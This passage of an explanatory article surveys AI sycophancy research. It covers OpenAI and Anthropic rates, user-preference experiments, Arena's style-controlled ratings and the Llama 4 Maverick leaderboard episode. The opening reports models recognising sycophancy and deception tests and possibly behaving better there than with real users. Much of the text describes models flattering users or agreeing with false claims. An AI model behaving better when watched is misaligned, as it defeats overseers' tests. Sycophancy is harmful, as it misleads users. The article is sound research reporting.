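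A growing problem with offline tests is that models might recognise a sycophancy test and behave better in it than they do with real users. In simulated coding work, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an outside safety group, found such awareness in 41.1% of samples in its own tests of deception and sabotage.

OpenAI checked for the effect of test awareness in the coding simulation by excluding every case in which either model had shown signs of knowing it was being tested. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious violations than GPT-5.6 Sol, so expressed awareness didn't explain the improvement. The check can't detect awareness that a model doesn't put into words, and it didn't cover sycophancy. Measurements from ordinary use, like those OpenAI made for GPT-5, are less prone to this problem because the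 conversations are real.

### Comparing rates between developers

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, reports sycophantic behaviour in 9% of real conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. The rate was higher in conversations about relationships (25%) and spirituality (38%). An automatic classifier judged whether Claude pushed back, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly.

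Claude's 9% sycophancy rate can't be compared directly with the 5.2% for gpt-5-main or the 14.5% for GPT-4o, because OpenAI used prompts designed to provoke sycophancy, while Anthropic used whatever people happened to ask. Anthropic's results also varied a lot by topic, so the same model would probably have had a higher overall rate if more users had asked about relationships.

The two companies also count different things. OpenAI's figure is a share of replies, and Anthropic's is a share of conversations. If a model has a probability p of being sycophantic in each reply, and the replies are independent, the chance of at least one sycophantic reply in a conversation with n replies is:

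share of conversations affected = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If replies were independent, a model that was sycophantic in 1% of replies would be sycophantic at least once in about 10% of ten-reply conversations. In practice, a model that has sided with a user once will often do so again, which narrows the gap, but the per-conversation rate can still be several times the per-reply rate.

Even scores from a single developer may not be comparable over time. OpenAI says it changes its policies, graders and datasets, and advises against comparing its latest safety results with those in earlier system cards unless it lists the two together.

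## Whether people prefer flattering answers

OpenAI released its April 2025 update partly because the users who tried it had seemed to like it. If directness lowers a model's scores, the drop should be clearest in measures of users' approval like that one. In experiments, people rate a critical chatbot lower than one that takes their side, but they don't give higher ratings to a chatbot that flatters them more than ordinary chatbots already do. Leaderboard voters seem to favour cheerfulness and unwarranted agreement only slightly.

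### Taking the user's side in a dispute

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 11 models, followed by three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two experiments, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes based on Reddit posts. Reddit readers had blamed the poster in each dispute, but GPT-4o had not. Each participant read one reply, which either endorsed the poster's conduct or agreed with the Reddit readers. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the critical replies came from a model that the researchers had told to be critical but polite.

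In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot over eight turns. One version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other disapproved of those actions.

Participants rated the affirming replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the affirming chatbot 6–9% more, and were 13% more willing to return to it. In the live chat, the affirming version raised quality ratings by 0.46 points and willingness to return by 0.61, on seven-point scales. People who had talked to it also felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

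A reply's tone mattered much less than whether it took the user's side. In one of the imagined-dispute experiments, Cheng and colleagues also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like, and found no significant effect on rated quality or willingness to return. A model that sides with the user in a neutral tone might therefore lose little approval.

The experiments had no neutral version for comparison, because people often read neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore measure the penalty for telling people they are wrong, which may be larger than the penalty for leaving out flattery.

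### Extra agreement in everyday decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann found no such reward for agreement when they made an ordinary chatbot more sycophantic. Their 1,510 participants each completed ten of 30 decision tasks, such as investing money, sharing a sum with a stranger or forecasting a company's earnings. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or first talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes. One chatbot imitated ordinary consumer products, and the other had an added instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning. On average, 62% of the ordinary chatbot's arguments supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one.

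Participants liked the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less, rating it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose the same chatbot for a later task, though this difference was only marginally significant. The researchers carried out this choice for a randomly selected 1% of participants, so it was not purely hypothetical. Usefulness ratings differed more by underlying model, with GPT-5.2 rated 0.18 points higher than GPT-4o.

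The ordinary chatbot also moved people away from their initial leanings, even though its advice was one-sided. To measure this, Conlon and Schwardmann compared participants leaning towards a higher choice, such as giving more money, with those leaning towards a lower one:

change in the gap = effect on those leaning high − effect on those leaning low

The ordinary chatbot lowered the first group's choices by 0.11 standard deviations and raised the second group's by 0.10, so the gap between them shrank by about 0.22. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap shrank by only 0.03, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Of the 249 experts surveyed, 82% had expected AI advice to widen the gap.

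Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery, discount it, and still learn from the facts. Consistent with this, conversations with the ordinary chatbot made participants more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Extra flattery removed most of the chatbot's influence on people's choices and did not make them like it more.

### Why the experiments disagree

The two studies tested different ranges of sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues compared roughly the usual level of affirmation with open disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared the usual level with an exaggerated one. People may dislike a chatbot that is much less agreeable than usual without wanting one that is more agreeable than usual.

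Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested how people rate a model prompted to be less or more sycophantic. They compared ordinary GPT-5.4-mini, with no special instructions, to three prompted versions: an "objective" one told to put accuracy before agreement, a mildly sycophantic one and a strongly sycophantic one. Each of 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, participants rated the objective version lower than the ordinary one by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. Neither sycophantic version differed significantly from the ordinary one.

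To make the three studies' results comparable, the next table divides each change by the difference between the highest and lowest possible ratings.

| Study | More direct version | Less direct version | Measure | Change with the more direct version | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | Critical | Affirming | Quality | −0.46 | −8% |
| Naveed and Fain | Objective | Ordinary | Satisfaction | −0.64 | −16% |
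| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary | Extra sycophantic | Usefulness | +0.07 | +2% |

If approval peaks near the level of agreement that chatbots already show, a small reduction in agreement should lower approval only slightly, and a large one should lower it much more. This would fit Yu and Rau's finding that trust rises with validation up to a point and then falls.

The objective version's loss may come partly from its manner. It was prompted to point out problems in the user's reasoning, and its largest loss was in respect. Naveed and Fain note that their prompts changed agreement and conversational style together, so they can't tell which change people disliked. The prompt had little effect on knowledge. The objective version scored 53.0% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with 54.3% for the ordinary version. Under repeated pressure from a user who was wrong, the objective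 version was 82% accurate and the ordinary version was 60% accurate.

The subject of the conversation may also matter, because someone describing a quarrel has a self-image to protect, while someone forecasting earnings for a bonus has a reason to want accurate advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots on personal topics in a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. People generally preferred advice from friends and family to advice from AI, but the sycophantic chatbot narrowed this preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale compared with the neutral one. Feeling understood explained more of the difference than increased certainty did. Some extra sycophancy may therefore attract users in personal conversations, even though it doesn't in decision tasks.

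The studies also measured preference differently. Cheng's participants used one chatbot and said how likely they were to return to it. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants used both kinds, without being told how they differed, and made a choice that could affect a later conversation. Using both may make flattery easier to notice, though neither study tested this.

### How votes become ratings

Developers also compare models on leaderboards built from human votes. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, explains how the site turns these votes into ratings. The site uses the Bradley–Terry model, as most reward models do, but gives each language model a single strength, β, instead of scoring each response. It estimates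 the strengths by logistic regression on all the votes and converts them to a scale on which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning a vote. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes, and a 20-point lead about 53%.

A model can win votes because its answers are better or because they look better. To separate the two, Li and colleagues added the answers' style to the regression:

log-odds that A wins = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

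Each z measures how the two answers differ in one feature, such as length, headings, lists or bold text, and each γ estimates how much that feature sways votes. For length, the starting point is:

relative difference = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing the difference in length by the total length of the two answers makes 20 extra tokens count far more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The remaining β is the model's rating with style held equal.

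Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to tie for first on hard prompts. The site has shown the adjusted ranking by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026).

### How much tone contributes

In April 2025, LMArena added tone and emojis to the regression. According to its *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted answers into five tones, from very negative (angry or dismissive) through neutral (calm and factual) to very positive (enthusiastic and encouraging). The table shows how each of the other four tones did against neutral before any adjustment, and the rating gap that would produce the same result.

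| Tone | Votes won against a neutral answer (%) | Equivalent rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 63.7 | +98 |
| Positive | 58.6 | +60 |
| Negative | 36.1 | −99 |
| Very negative | 54.0 | +28 |

Arena suggests that the odd-looking result for very negative answers comes from users who asked the chatbot to insult them for fun.

These gaps greatly overstate the effect of tone, because cheerful answers may also be longer or come from stronger models. In the full regression, the coefficient for length was 0.238, and the coefficients for tone ranged from −0.043 (negative) to 0.029 (very positive). The coefficient for emojis was almost zero.

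The regression roughly implies that switching from a neutral to a very positive tone would add about 13 to 22 rating points, enough to win 52–53% of votes against an otherwise equal model. This estimate assumes that LMArena scaled the tone features by their standard deviations, as it did for length, and that neutral and very positive answers each make up between 10% and 50% of the total. By comparison, a one-standard-deviation advantage in length adds about 41 points.

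Controlling for tone and style together lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, and raised the rank of Claude 3.7, which had a more subdued style. But the adjustment may also remove some real differences in quality, because longer answers can be more complete and encouragement can be useful.

In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) tested whether such adjustments help, using about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. Their percentages work out to about 18 rating points for a one-standard-deviation increase in bold text, 14 for length, 6 for emojis and 27 for varied vocabulary. Adjusting for all the features they measured moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, and GPT-OSS-120B fell 48 places. Yet the adjusted rankings did not agree better with outside tests of capability. The researchers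 recommend publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings.

### A model tuned for votes

Developers can optimise a model for this kind of leaderboard, as Meta did with Llama 4 Maverick. When Meta launched the open-weight model in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", as quoted by Willison. That version ranked second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. It had an expressive, emoji-filled style that the public version lacked, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

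LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests and added the public version to the leaderboard. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that it was changing its policies and that Meta should have made clear that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Meta had labelled the entry experimental and that the rules at the time did not specifically forbid customised models.

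By 12 April, the public version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The Decoder notes that the differences in score between models were often marginal, so the drop of 30 places may reflect a small difference in score. The two versions may also have differed in more than tone. The experimental version's fall under style and sentiment control suggests that presentation earned it some votes, but the episode doesn't show how many of those votes were due to flattery, or whether the tuning made the model less capable.

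Developers other than Meta could also select for votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that some companies tested models privately on the site and disclosed only selected scores. A developer who tries several versions and publishes the highest-rated one will favour whatever voters like, even without training on their votes.

### Votes when the user is wrong

A cheerful answer isn't necessarily sycophantic, so the sentiment results don't show whether voters reward agreement with a false claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues come closer to testing this with a graded sample of 12,759 Chatbot Arena votes. They labelled an answer inappropriate agreement if it failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting, and inappropriate pushback if it strongly challenged a valid one.

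| What differed between the two answers | Voters chose the answer with the fault (% of all votes) | Voters chose the answer without it (% of all votes) |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate agreement | 10.9 | 8.8 |
| Inappropriate pushback | 2.2 | 6.3 |

When only one answer agreed inappropriately, that answer won about 55% of the time. That equals a lead of 37 rating points, but only in the fifth of cases where the answers differed in this way. If a model that never agrees inappropriately competed with otherwise equal models that do so in 20% of their answers, it would win about 45% of the contests against those answers and half of the rest. Its overall win rate would be 48.9%, which puts it only about 7 points behind.

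Voters penalize needless contradiction much more heavily. When only one of the two answers wrongly pushed back, it won just 26% of the time. A developer who makes a model more argumentative across the board could therefore lose many votes because of the model's errors rather than its honesty. When the user's claim was invalid but the user seemed open to disagreement, however, the less agreeable answer won slightly more often.

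These comparisons control for whether the user's claim was valid, but not for the quality of the rest of the answer. If weaker models agree inappropriately more often, they will lose votes for their other faults, and the comparisons will understate how much voters like agreement. A cleaner test would show voters two answers with the same content and add flattery to only one.

### The penalty for directness

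Together, these estimates suggest that a model with a neutral tone and no unwarranted agreement might rate about 20 to 30 points below an equally capable model that is very cheerful and agrees too readily. The neutral model would still win about 46–47% of votes between the two. This estimate is rough because it adds two observational effects that may overlap. The penalty could also be larger in conversations about personal disputes. The largest part of the estimate comes from tone, so a model could probably avoid much of the penalty by staying friendly while correcting mistakes.

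Developers have reasons to care about even this small loss. Where models' scores are close together, 20 points can move a model several places in the ranking, and companies advertise their rank. As the GPT-4o update showed, users' ratings can also influence what a company releases and how it trains its models. A team that doesn't also measure accuracy may therefore see lower approval as a fault in the model.

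People can approve of a model less and still get as much from it. In a second experiment by Naveed and Fain, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions. Users can also reward affirmation without recognizing it. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described the affirming chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest".
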